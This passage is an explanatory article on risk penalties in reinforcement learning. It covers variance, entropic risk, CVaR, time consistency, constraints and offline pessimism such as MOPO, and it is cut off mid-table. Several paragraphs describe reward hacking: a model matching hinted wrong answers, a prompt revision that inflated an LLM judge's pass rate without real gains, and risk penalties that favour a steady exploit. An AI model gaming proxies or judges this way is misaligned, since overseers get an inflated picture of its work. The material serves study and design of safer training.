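# Risk penalties in reinforcement learning and how their weights are chosen

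## Return minus a weighted risk cost

A risk penalty in reinforcement learning is a quantity that designers subtract from a learning program's expected reward so that training favours more cautious behaviour. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action, after which the environment moves to a new state and yields a number, the reward. Ordinary training looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward on average. The penalty is the amount of risk multiplied by a weight the designer sets. "Risk" here can mean results that vary widely from run to run, reliance on an inaccurate model of the world, behaviour unlike anything the designers have seen, or damage to things unrelated to the task.

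*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the basic terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, say 65°F. The actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a sensible one turns the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

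The return is the total reward over one run, or episode. Many designers discount later rewards, in which case the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, for some γ between 0 and 1. (At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.) Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different days, and the standard goal is to maximise the expected return, meaning the probability-weighted average. The penalised goal is to maximise

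expected return − λ × risk

where λ, the conservatism weight, is a number that is zero or more. At λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning. As λ grows, the best policy gives up more and more return for each reduction in risk. For language models, Lambert writes the penalty into the reward itself, as the original reward minus λ times a regularising term. The two versions agree whenever the risk is a sum of costs that the agent runs up step by step.

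### Where plain maximisation goes wrong

A policy with the higher average return can still risk a severe loss. If one policy earns 10 on every run, and another earns 12 on ninety-nine runs out of a hundred and loses 150 on the remaining one, the second averages 10.38, so maximising expected return selects it. That may be right for an operator who runs the policy a million times and can absorb the losses, but it is a poor choice for someone who will run it once. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction. They say that expected return is risk-neutral and that designers should penalise variability when they will use a policy only a few times. They add that in some hazardous settings a good policy has to avoid certain states altogether. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the medical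 example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a minority. A doctor might well choose a gentler treatment even though its typical result is slightly worse.

The other failure comes from errors in whatever the agent is maximising. Suppose a hundred plans are all truly worth 10, and a learned model estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 2. The highest of the hundred estimates will average about 15. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate therefore expects 15 and gets 10, because maximisation favours overestimates even when the model is unbiased on a typical plan. Rigter describes the same problem in agents that train inside a model of their environment learned from a fixed set of records. The policy learns to exploit regions that the records do not cover, where the model is inaccurate.

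The reward can be wrong in the same way. The agent trains on a proxy reward, while the true reward measures what the designers want. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a language model answers multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. On those questions, the proxy reward is given for matching the hinted answer and the true reward only for the correct answer, so the two go to different answers when the hint is wrong. Researchers can build both rewards in the laboratory because they have the answer key. Elsewhere, the true reward is usually unavailable during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists hand-written objectives and rewards inferred from human feedback as the usual substitutes.

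Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of the latter kind. In its basic form, developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's choices between pairs of answers, and train a second network to predict those choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer is a single action. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that is already capable, and this starting model is usually also the reference policy, a trusted way of behaving from which designers measure distance. According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 penalise the trained model's KL divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence is an average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities.

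The second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. In the most common design, the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and training fits these probabilities to the recorded choices. A one-point lead predicts a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead predicts 95%. The scores are a proxy for what users want, and Lambert writes that optimizing too hard for these scores usually makes them keep rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Models start giving long, confident answers that help nobody, or repeating rare words that score well because of a quirk in the reward model.

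Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or fail to improve it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports an example of the second kind in a production system. An automatic prompt revision raised the system's pass rate with a language-model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed. No reinforcement learning was involved, which suggests that the problem comes from optimising a faulty score by any method.

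Errors in a proxy do no harm if they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, as Wahi points out, if the proxy overstates every outcome by the same amount, the best policy stays the same. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) treats errors as dangerous when some bad output has a higher proxy reward than the best output. Definitions of reward hacking vary. The discounting paper counts any state and action where the proxy far exceeds the true reward, which would include an error that no policy ever exploits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead counts cases where the trained policy's true return falls below the reference policy's. That definition misses a policy that games the proxy but still has a slightly higher true return than the reference.

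### What the penalty can measure

Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation that remains even for someone who knows the odds exactly, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would put the chances at fifty-fifty, the same as for the coin, but could remove the uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

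Departure from expected behaviour need not involve odds. A babysitter who has kept to the same evening routine for years might one night drive the children to the coast. The trip may be safe, but the parents' confidence was based on hundreds of uneventful evenings at home, which are weak evidence about a night drive.

Each of these calls for its own penalty. For aleatoric uncertainty, the designer penalises the spread of returns or the worst returns, and collecting more data will not remove this penalty. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the data come in. To discourage departure, the designer penalises distance from a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* does this by comparing occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit over time.

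The penalties are poor substitutes for one another. If a learned model wrongly predicts a steady return of 20 from some unexplored region, the predicted variance is zero, and so is the variance penalty. A penalty on ignorance doesn't discourage a bet on roulette, because the odds are known. Rigter makes a similar point about methods that prepare for the worst environment consistent with the data, which guard against epistemic uncertainty but remain neutral about randomness within any one environment.

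A single prediction can contain both kinds of uncertainty, and there is a standard way to separate them. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the next toss is 0.25. Of this, 0.21 would remain even if the coin's probability were known, and the other 0.04 is the variance of that unknown probability. Observing a thousand tosses would remove nearly all of the 0.04 but none of the 0.21.

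Engineers can rarely list every possibility as in the coin example, so they often use an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task on different samples of data or from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and can differ more where data are thin. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) uses the variance across an ensemble's models to represent epistemic uncertainty and the noise the models predict to represent aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose three reward models score one answer 6, 6 and 6, and another 2, 7 and 12. The second answer has the higher mean, 7 against 6, but subtracting half the standard deviation lowers its score to about 5, so the first answer wins. Valuing an option below its estimate because the estimate is uncertain is called pessimism. A clear weakness of this method is that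 all three models can agree and be wrong.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, and concludes that the distinction is clear only within a given model of the situation. Adding a sensor can therefore turn what looked like randomness into something the agent can learn.

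### What the weight means

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes, and risk is the expected number of near misses with pedestrians. Route A has a return of 10 and a risk of 1. Route B has a return of 14 and a risk of 5. With a risk weight of λ, the penalised scores are 10 − λ for A and 14 − 5λ for B.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | B |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 | B |
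| 1 | 9 | 9 | tie |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | A |

The choice changes at λ = 1 because B has four more units of return and four more near misses. λ is therefore an exchange rate, the amount of return the designer would give up to prevent one near miss.

If every reward is multiplied by ten, perhaps because it is now counted in cents instead of dimes, the returns become 100 and 140, the near misses stay at 1 and 5, and the flip moves to λ = 10. A designer who left λ at 1 would now see B win by 135 to 99, although nothing about the robot or the streets has changed. A reported "penalty weight of 1" is therefore uninformative without the units of both terms. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) write in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own" and that a value which works for one task or network may fail on another.

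The effect of rescaling depends on the risk measure. If the 1 and the 5 were standard deviations of return, they would grow tenfold along with the returns, and the preference would still flip at λ = 1. If they were variances, they would grow a hundredfold, and the preference would flip at λ = 0.1. RLHF has a subtler version of this scaling problem. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change its predictions, but the gaps between scores depend on how consistently the human judges agreed. Noisier judges produce smaller gaps, so the same weight would make the risk penalty larger relative to differences in reward.

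### Penalties and limits

The designer could cap near misses instead of penalising them, by maximising expected return subject to an average of at most 3. Route A stays below this cap, but Route B exceeds it. If the robot takes B with probability p and A otherwise, its expected return is 10 + 4p and its expected number of near misses is 1 + 4p. The cap therefore allows p up to one half, which gives an expected return of 12.

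The cap also implies a weight. Raising it from 3 to 3.1 increases the robot's best possible return by 0.1, to 12.1, so at the margin each unit of allowed risk adds one unit of return. This rate is again λ = 1, the weight at which the routes score equally for the penalised robot. Some algorithms search for this weight by raising and lowering λ during training. Ramirez and colleagues note that a cap is practical because it keeps the units of the thing it limits. For example, "at most three near misses" means the same after someone rescales the rewards.

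This correspondence is quite general. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that limits and weights produce the same trade-off curve, provided that rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within the limits. Their proof relies on mixing, as in the robot example. Any two policies can be blended into a third by mixing their occupancy measures, and its expected return and expected costs are mixed in the same proportions. The curve of best return against allowed risk is therefore concave, and every point on it is optimal for some choice of weights. The result holds approximately for neural networks, with a gap that shrinks as the network becomes able to represent more policies accurately.

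Even the right weight may not determine which policy to use. At λ = 1 the robot scores 9 on route A, 9 on route B and 9 on every mixture, so the penalty gives it no reason to choose the equal mix that the cap requires. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a small monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remainder as possible in a third place. It can solve the task by tossing a fair coin to choose between the available moves. With weights below 1, the agent neglects at least one of the regions, and with a weight above 1, it stays in one region permanently. When both weights are exactly 1, all policies score the same.

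The problem is worse when the agent cannot randomise. If the robot has a third route, C, with return 11.5 and risk 3, and must commit to one route, C is the best choice under the cap. But C beats A only when λ is below 0.75 and beats B only when λ is above 1.25, so no weight selects it. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a smooth one-variable problem. Every weight below 1 leads to one extreme and every weight above 1 leads to the other, so the penalty cannot reach the solution between them that meets the limit. They conclude that designers should state a non-negotiable requirement as a limit, but allow that penalties may suit softer preferences better.

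An average cap also doesn't limit the risk of each trip, so the robot still takes the route with five expected near misses on half of its trips. And the equivalence that Paternain and colleagues proved covers only costs that add up step by step and average out across a mixture, which variance does not. If the 1 and the 5 had been variances of return, the equal mix would have a variance of 7, with 3 from the average variance within the routes and 4 from the difference between their average returns of 10 and 14. The mix would then exceed the cap by more than route B does alone.

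## Penalising variable returns and bad outcomes

Suppose an agent has three options. A gives a return of 10 for certain. B gives 14 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, which averages 11.6. C gives 10 with probability 0.9 and 34 otherwise, which averages 12.4. An agent that maximises expected return picks C and ranks B second. A cautious person might prefer A to B because B has a one-in-ten chance of a return of −10, but nobody has a reason to prefer A to C, which never gives less than 10. Designers who want to penalise chance variation in returns mostly use variance, entropic risk or conditional value at risk, and these measures differ in how they treat B and C.

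### Three ways to score a gamble

The mean-variance objective is the oldest. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, traces it to Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. The agent maximises

expected return − λ × variance of return

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. λ is the amount of average return the designer would give up to remove one squared unit of spread. B's outcomes lie 2.4 above its mean and 21.6 below it, and C's lie 2.4 below and 21.6 above, so both have a variance of 51.84. At λ = 0.05 each loses 2.59, which leaves B with 9.01 and C with 9.81. A keeps its 10 and wins. C comes second only because it sometimes pays 34.

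Entropic risk, also known as exponential utility, replaces the average return with

−(1/η) × ln E[e^(−ηG)]

where G is the return, E is the expected value and η is the agent's aversion to risk. The exponential grows quickly as the return falls, so bad outcomes dominate the average, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of return. A certain 10 still scores 10. As η approaches zero the score approaches the ordinary mean, and as η grows it approaches the worst possible return. At η = 0.1, B scores about 7.06 and C about 10.95. The agent now ranks C first, then A, then B.

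When η is small, this is almost the same as a variance penalty. The exponential e^(−ηG) is then roughly 1 − ηG + η²G²/2, and its average is 1 − ηE[G] + η²E[G²]/2. Since ln(1 + x) is roughly x − x²/2, the logarithm of that average is −ηE[G] + (η²/2)(E[G²] − E[G]²), ignoring terms in η³ and beyond. The last bracket is the variance. Multiplying by −1/η gives

E[G] − (η/2) × variance

plus terms in η² and higher. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the same expansion for costs. An aversion of 0.1 is therefore the counterpart of λ = 0.05.

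The approximation is good at η = 0.01, where the formula gives B a score of 11.34 and the exact score is 11.32. At η = 0.1 the formula gives 9.01, but the exact score is 7.06. Most of that gap comes from the next term in the series, η²/6 times the average cubed deviation from the mean. Unlike variance, this average depends on whether returns deviate above or below the mean. It is about −995 for B and +995 for C, so at η = 0.1 the term lowers B's score by 1.66 and raises C's by the same amount.

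Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average return over the worst share τ of outcomes. Level 1 gives the ordinary mean, and levels near 0 give the worst case. B's worst tenth is the loss, so its CVaR at level 0.1 is −10. Its worst fifth is half losses and half wins, which average 2. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use a formula that handles such splits:

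CVaR = the maximum over b of b − (1/τ) × E[max(b − G, 0)]

Here b is a target return and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For B at level 0.2, the best target is 14. The return falls 24 short of it one time in ten, so the average shortfall is 2.4, and the formula gives 14 − 2.4/0.2 = 2.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.05 | 10 | 9.01 | 9.81 |
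| Entropic risk, η = 0.1 | 10 | 7.06 | 10.95 |
| CVaR, level 0.1 | 10 | −10 | 10 |

CVaR scores A and C equally, because C's chance of 34 lies outside its worst tenth. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, use a borrowed term, "blindness to success", for this weakness and address it by mixing the mean with CVaR. The mixture can also be written as return minus a weighted risk. If the risk is the gap between the mean and the CVaR, the objective is (1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR. At λ = 0.5, C scores 11.2, A 10 and B 0.8. This λ has no units, but it should not exceed 1. At λ = 1.5 the mean counts negatively, so C's score drops to 8.8 and A wins again.

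### Coherence

A risk measure is monotone if an option that does at least as well as another in every circumstance never gets a worse score. Mean-variance is not monotone, as C shows. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives another example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a second has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four circumstances. With a weight of 1, mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second even though its cost is never lower and is sometimes higher.

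Monotonicity is one of four conditions that define a coherent risk measure. To explain them, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a regulator who makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover its risk. A guaranteed extra cost of 5 should raise the deposit by 5. Switching currencies should convert the deposit at the same rate. Two robots together should need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly. CVaR meets all four conditions. Entropic risk is monotone and handles guaranteed costs correctly but fails the other two. Because it fails the currency condition, a designer who multiplies every reward by ten has to divide η by ten to keep the same preferences.

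Value at risk, the cut-off below which the worst share τ of returns lies, is monotone but can fail the condition on combined risks. It also does not depend on how bad the returns below the cut-off are. B's value at risk at level 0.2 is 14, and would still be 14 if the loss were ten million.

Coherence matters more in some tasks than in others. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that the condition on combined risks makes sense for low-level control, where a humanoid robot cannot treat keeping its torso upright and holding its gaze as separate tasks. Monotonicity is much harder to give up. Variance also has a practical drawback. Prashanth and Fu report that finding the best mean-variance policy in discounted problems is NP-hard even when the environment is known exactly, so practical algorithms search for a good policy without a guarantee of finding the best one.

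### Plans that stop looking optimal midway

Suppose an agent with a variance penalty of λ = 0.05 has taken option C and can throw away any part of what it receives. Its best advance plan is to discard about 13 if it receives the lucky outcome of 34, because the smaller spread raises the score from 9.81 to 10.56. Once the 34 has arrived, no uncertainty remains, and discarding 13 would only reduce its return by 13. This is called time inconsistency, because the plan that was optimal at the start is no longer optimal even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

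CVaR never rewards that kind of waste, but it is inconsistent too. Suppose an episode goes well with probability 0.9 and returns 10. Otherwise the agent must choose between a sure −5 and a gamble that returns 0 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The bad branch makes up the worst tenth of episodes, so CVaR at level 0.1, calculated at the start, equals that branch's average, which is −2 with the gamble and −5 without it. The best plan at the start is therefore to gamble. But if the agent reaches the bad branch and applies CVaR again from there, the gamble scores −20 and the agent takes the sure loss. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the kind of plan chosen at the start as a precommitment strategy, meaning one that is optimal for an agent that sticks to it.

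A dynamic risk measure removes the conflict by working backwards. The agent scores the last step's outcomes, adds that score to the reward of the step before, scores the result, and so on:

ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃ + …)))

where ρ is a one-step measure such as CVaR. In the example, the bad branch is worth −5 both beforehand and on arrival, so the agent always plans to take the sure loss and always takes it. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a theorem that, under some basic conditions, every time-consistent measure has this recursive form.

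The caution in dynamic CVaR compounds with each step. Rigter gives a two-step example in which a good and a bad transition are equally likely each time. The worst half of the runs cost either 2 or 4, with an average of 3, which is the whole-episode (or static) CVaR at level 0.5. Dynamic CVaR assumes the bad half at both steps and gives 4. Over ten such steps, the agent would be preparing for a bad transition every time, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. The dynamic value is also hard to explain to anyone who wants to know how bad a bad episode will be.

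Entropic risk avoids this conflict. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the agent can compute an episode's score one step at a time, using the same η at every step. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), entropic risk is the only convex risk measure that is time-consistent and depends only on the distribution of final outcomes, apart from technical exceptions. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) restates the theorem in a form that allows any constant risk aversion, up to the infinitely averse case. A designer who wants both properties must therefore accept that η depends on the units of reward.

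Entropic risk is also numerically unstable. With an aversion of 10, a return of −30 contributes e³⁰⁰, a number with 131 digits. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained agents to cross a ten-by-ten grid beside a cliff. Each move gave a reward of −1, a fall gave −10, and one move in five could go in an unintended direction. At an aversion of 1, the agent took a longer route away from the edge. At 10, the estimated values exploded and the agent never reached its goal. Their own algorithm works with logarithms and rescales its updates, though they concede that it may not be stable in every setting.

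### Remembering the episode so far

Designers can instead keep the whole-episode criterion and give the agent the memory it needs to carry out its original plan. For CVaR, Wang and colleagues fix the target b and add the unmet part of it to the state, subtracting each reward as it arrives. Minimising the expected shortfall is then an ordinary step-by-step problem, and an outer search finds the best b. In the example above, with a target of 0, the expected shortfall is 2 for the gamble and 5 for the sure loss, so the agent still gambles when it reaches the bad branch.

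In distributional reinforcement learning, the network predicts many quantiles of the return instead of just its mean, and the average of the lowest ones estimates the CVaR. A common shortcut is to recompute that average in every state and pick the action with the highest value. Moghimi and Ku warn against this because it restarts the criterion at each step, so the resulting policy may not be optimal for either the whole-episode measure or the recursive one. Their method instead tracks the reward so far and uses the predicted distribution of whole-episode returns to update the criterion.

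They tested it on a simulator of HIV treatment in which drugs vary randomly in effectiveness. The objective gave a weight of 0.4 to the mean and 0.6 to the worst tenth. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, their best method averaged 100.3, with 53.8 in the worst tenth. An agent using the shortcut averaged 87.9, with 30.8 in the worst tenth. However, the two used different learning algorithms, and the same whole-episode objective with a third algorithm scored only 55.0 and 16.2. Much of the gap may therefore have causes other than the risk measure.

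Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, compared static and dynamic CVaR. Each agent sells a one-year option on a basket of four bank stocks, worth about $12 at the start, and trades the stocks daily to offset its risk. One agent was trained to minimise static CVaR, the average of the worst 5% of final losses. Six others were trained to minimise dynamic CVaR, the recursive version, at the same level, each with a different loss function for estimating risk. Zhang and Godin then tested all seven agents on 10,000 simulated price paths.

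| | Static CVaR | Dynamic CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit, one year | 0.22 | about −1.1 |
| Average of worst 5% of losses, one year | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| Average of worst 5% of losses, two months | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

The static agent did better, both on average and in its worst cases, on the year-long task it had trained for. When Zhang and Godin ran the same agents on an option with two months left, the dynamic agents had smaller tail losses. The static agent therefore suits a trader who will hold the position for the full year and judge it at the end. A trader who might have to justify the remaining risk at any point has reason to give up about 1.3 in average profit to use the dynamic agent. The training methods also differed somewhat, so the risk measure may not explain all of the difference in results.

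Penalising risk at each step can also reduce risk over the whole episode. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) tested planners that penalise the tail of each step's cost, for agents that are unsure what state they are in. These planners also had the best whole-episode CVaR in every environment, although they did not optimise it. In a version of Pac-Man they collided with ghosts less often but had a slightly lower average return, and in a navigation task their average return improved as well.

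All tail measures must be estimated from little data, since at level 0.01 only one episode in a hundred falls in the tail. Wang and colleagues proved that the performance unavoidably lost while learning grows in proportion to 1/√τ, where τ is the tail level. In the hedging study, the static agent trained on its worst 1% of losses had an average loss of 9.42 across that 1%, while the agent trained on its worst 5% averaged 5.26 across its own worst 1%. Zhang and Godin suggest that sparse samples made training unstable.

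Risk aversion can also stop an agent from collecting the data it needs. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent with a CVaR limit on its costs. They placed it in a maze with a short route where a guard sometimes appeared and a longer, safe route. When the guard appeared rarely enough, the agent took neither route. The researchers think it explored too cautiously to learn that the long route was acceptable.

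### A reward that is wrong but steady

Variance, entropic risk and CVaR are all computed from the specified reward, even if it is flawed. Suppose an honest policy returns 14 or 6 with equal probability, for a mean of 10 and a variance of 16. Another policy exploits a flaw in the proxy reward and returns 9 every time while achieving nothing. An agent that maximises expected return picks the honest policy. A risk-averse agent picks the exploit if it uses a variance penalty with weight λ above 0.0625, entropic risk with aversion above about 0.13, or CVaR at level 0.5, which gives the honest policy a score of 6. The exploit always scores 9 because its return never varies. In this case the penalty causes the reward hacking, and a heavier weight increases the exploit's advantage.

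This follows from the formulas, and an experiment by Granados and Pacheco shows the same insensitivity where no hacking was involved. In a pole-balancing task with no randomness in its dynamics, their entropic value estimates were close to those of an ordinary agent. The prompt revision that Wahi studied is also consistent with this. It raised the judge's pass rate but not the system's precision, and the variance of a single pass-or-fail result fell from 0.178 to 0.160, so a variance penalty would have slightly favoured the revision.

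CVaR offers some protection against wrong probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone explain that any coherent risk measure equals the expected value under the worst probabilities in some set. For CVaR at level 0.2, that set lets each outcome become up to five times as likely. Raising the probability of B's loss from 0.1 to 0.5 gives an average return of 2, which is B's CVaR. But CVaR keeps the returns that the proxy assigns, so if every run of an exploit has a return of 9, changing the probabilities cannot lower its score.

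All three measures do penalise an exploit that sometimes fails and earns a low proxy reward when it does. They can also penalise uncertainty about the reward itself if designers apply them to the spread of several reward models' scores for the same answer, instead of the spread of returns across episodes.

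## Penalising an uncertain model of the environment

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of records, such as hospital charts or driving logs, so the agent cannot test its estimates before deployment. In ordinary training, an agent that overrates an action soon takes it, sees the result and corrects the estimate. An offline agent keeps the error, and because it looks for the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose overrated ones, as in the earlier example of the hundred plans.

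Uneven records make this worse. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate it with a bandit, a problem in which the agent only chooses between actions with noisy rewards. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of N observations has a standard error of 1/√N. Suppose the best action has a true mean of 1 and appears 100 times in the records, while twenty other actions have a true mean of 0 and appear once each. The estimate for the best action will be close to 1, but the highest of the twenty other estimates will be about 1.9 on average. An agent that picks the highest estimate will choose one of the twenty worse actions about 96% of the time.

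### Penalties that shrink with more data

Jin and colleagues analyse a remedy that subtracts the width of a confidence interval from each estimate. With a penalty of 1/√N, an action with 4 observations loses 0.5 and one with 100 loses 0.1. In the example, each of the twenty rare actions has a single observation and loses 1. That is not enough, because at least one of those observations is often far too high, and the agent still chooses wrongly about 44% of the time. A penalty of 3/√N cuts this to about 0.2%. The weight is the number of standard errors subtracted, and it has to be large enough for all the intervals to contain the true values at the same time.

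When they do all hold, the agent loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, which is 0.6 in the example, however little it knows about the bad actions. The chosen action's true value is at least its penalised estimate, which is at least the best action's penalised estimate because the agent picked the highest. The best action's penalised estimate is at most two penalties below its true value, because the raw estimate can be one penalty too low and subtracting the penalty lowers it by one more.

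Jin and colleagues prove the same for longer tasks, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. For environments that are linear in known features, they also prove that no method can improve on this by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode. Their penalty is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign reversed. An online agent seeks out rare actions to learn from them, but an offline agent can't learn that way, so it avoids them.

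The guarantee is only useful if the records cover what the best policy does. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes a coefficient for how well the records cover the states that a target policy visits. When this coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier advises practitioners whose records have poor coverage to delay deployment until they can collect more data.

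### From model error to a penalised reward

Counting observations works when states recur, but a robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits the same state twice. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) instead trains neural networks to predict the next state, and trains the policy on episodes simulated with this model. To stop the policy from exploiting the model's errors, it replaces the reward r with r − λu, where u estimates the model's error for the current state and action.

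The derivation starts with a single step. Let the value of a state be the expected return from that state onwards in the real environment. For a given state and action, let G be the average value of the next state according to the model, minus its average value in reality. If the model predicts with certainty that a robot will reach a state worth 50, but in reality the robot falls into a state worth 0 one time in ten, then G is 50 − 45 = 5.

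To extend this to a whole episode, imagine following a policy for j steps in the model and then switching to reality. With j = 0 this gives the true return, and as j grows it approaches the model's prediction. Each increase of j by one moves a single transition from reality into the model, which changes the expected return by the average G at that step, suitably discounted. Adding up the changes gives

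predicted return − true return = γ × expected discounted sum of G

where the sum runs over an imagined episode. The true return is therefore the expected discounted sum of r − γG in the model, and it is at least the sum of r − γ|G|.

The agent can't compute G, because it doesn't know the real values, but it can bound it. If no reward is larger than r_max in absolute size, no value is larger than r_max/(1 − γ). So |G| is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times d, where d is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. (The paper's appendix equates d with the largest difference in the probability of any event, which is only half as large.) An error estimate is admissible if u is at least d for every state and action. Setting λ = γ × r_max/(1 − γ) then gives

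true return ≥ expected discounted sum of (r − λu) in the model

so training on the penalised reward raises a floor under the real return. The floor can be very low. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99. In the robot example d is 0.2, so the penalty for that step is at least 19.8, although the model's error inflates the prediction by only 4.95.

Their main result, Theorem 4.4, compares the trained policy with any other policy π:

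true return of trained policy ≥ true return of π − 2λ × ε(π)

where ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of u when π runs in the model. The proof repeats the steps of the bandit argument. The trained policy's true return is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of π. That is the predicted return of π minus λε(π), and the prediction can itself be too low by up to λε(π). If π is the policy that produced the records, the model should be accurate along its path, so the trained policy should do at least about as well. The trained policy can also leave the records behind where the model remains accurate. But the derivation uses the same r in the model and in reality, so it gives no protection against a wrong reward.

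### What replaces the admissible estimate

Nobody can check that an estimate is admissible without knowing the real environment. Yu and colleagues instead use an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and they set u to the largest predicted standard deviation. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. A predicted standard deviation nominally measures aleatoric uncertainty. The benchmark simulators are deterministic, so there it presumably reflects the network's own errors, but in a noisy environment u would also penalise genuine randomness.

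The meaning of λ changes too. In the theory, the discount and the largest reward determine it. In practice, Yu and colleagues tried 1 and 5 on most datasets, with a few other values, and kept the one that gave the best final performance. This tuned λ has to convert standard deviations of predicted states into units of reward and correct for an uncertainty estimate that is generally too high or too low. A tuned value of 1 is therefore not necessarily less cautious than 99. Choosing λ by final performance also requires tests in the real environment, which a strictly offline designer can't run.

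In 2020, MOPO had the highest average score on 6 of 12 standard datasets of simulated running robots, including all three that recorded a policy's training up to a set level of skill. On a dataset for a one-legged hopper that included expert runs, it scored 24 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while simply imitating the recorded behaviour scored 112.

The tests that isolate the penalty are more informative. In two of them, Yu and colleagues changed the goal after collecting the data, so the policy had to do something that was not in the data.

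| Average return | Best episode in records | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, same goal | not reported | 6,406 | 6,409 |
| Two-legged robot, must also jump | 1,809 | 4,017 | −981 |
| Four-legged robot, must run at 30° | 2,312 | 2,531 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference to the average return on the first task but made a large difference on the other two. The jumping result is noisy, however. An almost identical algorithm without the penalty averaged 2,971 on that task, but only 14 on the 30° task. When the four-legged robot had to run at 60°, MOPO scored only 841, less than half the return of the best recorded episode.

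### Which estimates track real model error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested whether such statistics detect the errors that matter. They trained policies inside a model with no penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined steps in the true simulator. They measured the rank correlation between each statistic and the model's actual error, where 1 means the two rank the steps identically.

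| Statistic | Two-legged robot | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
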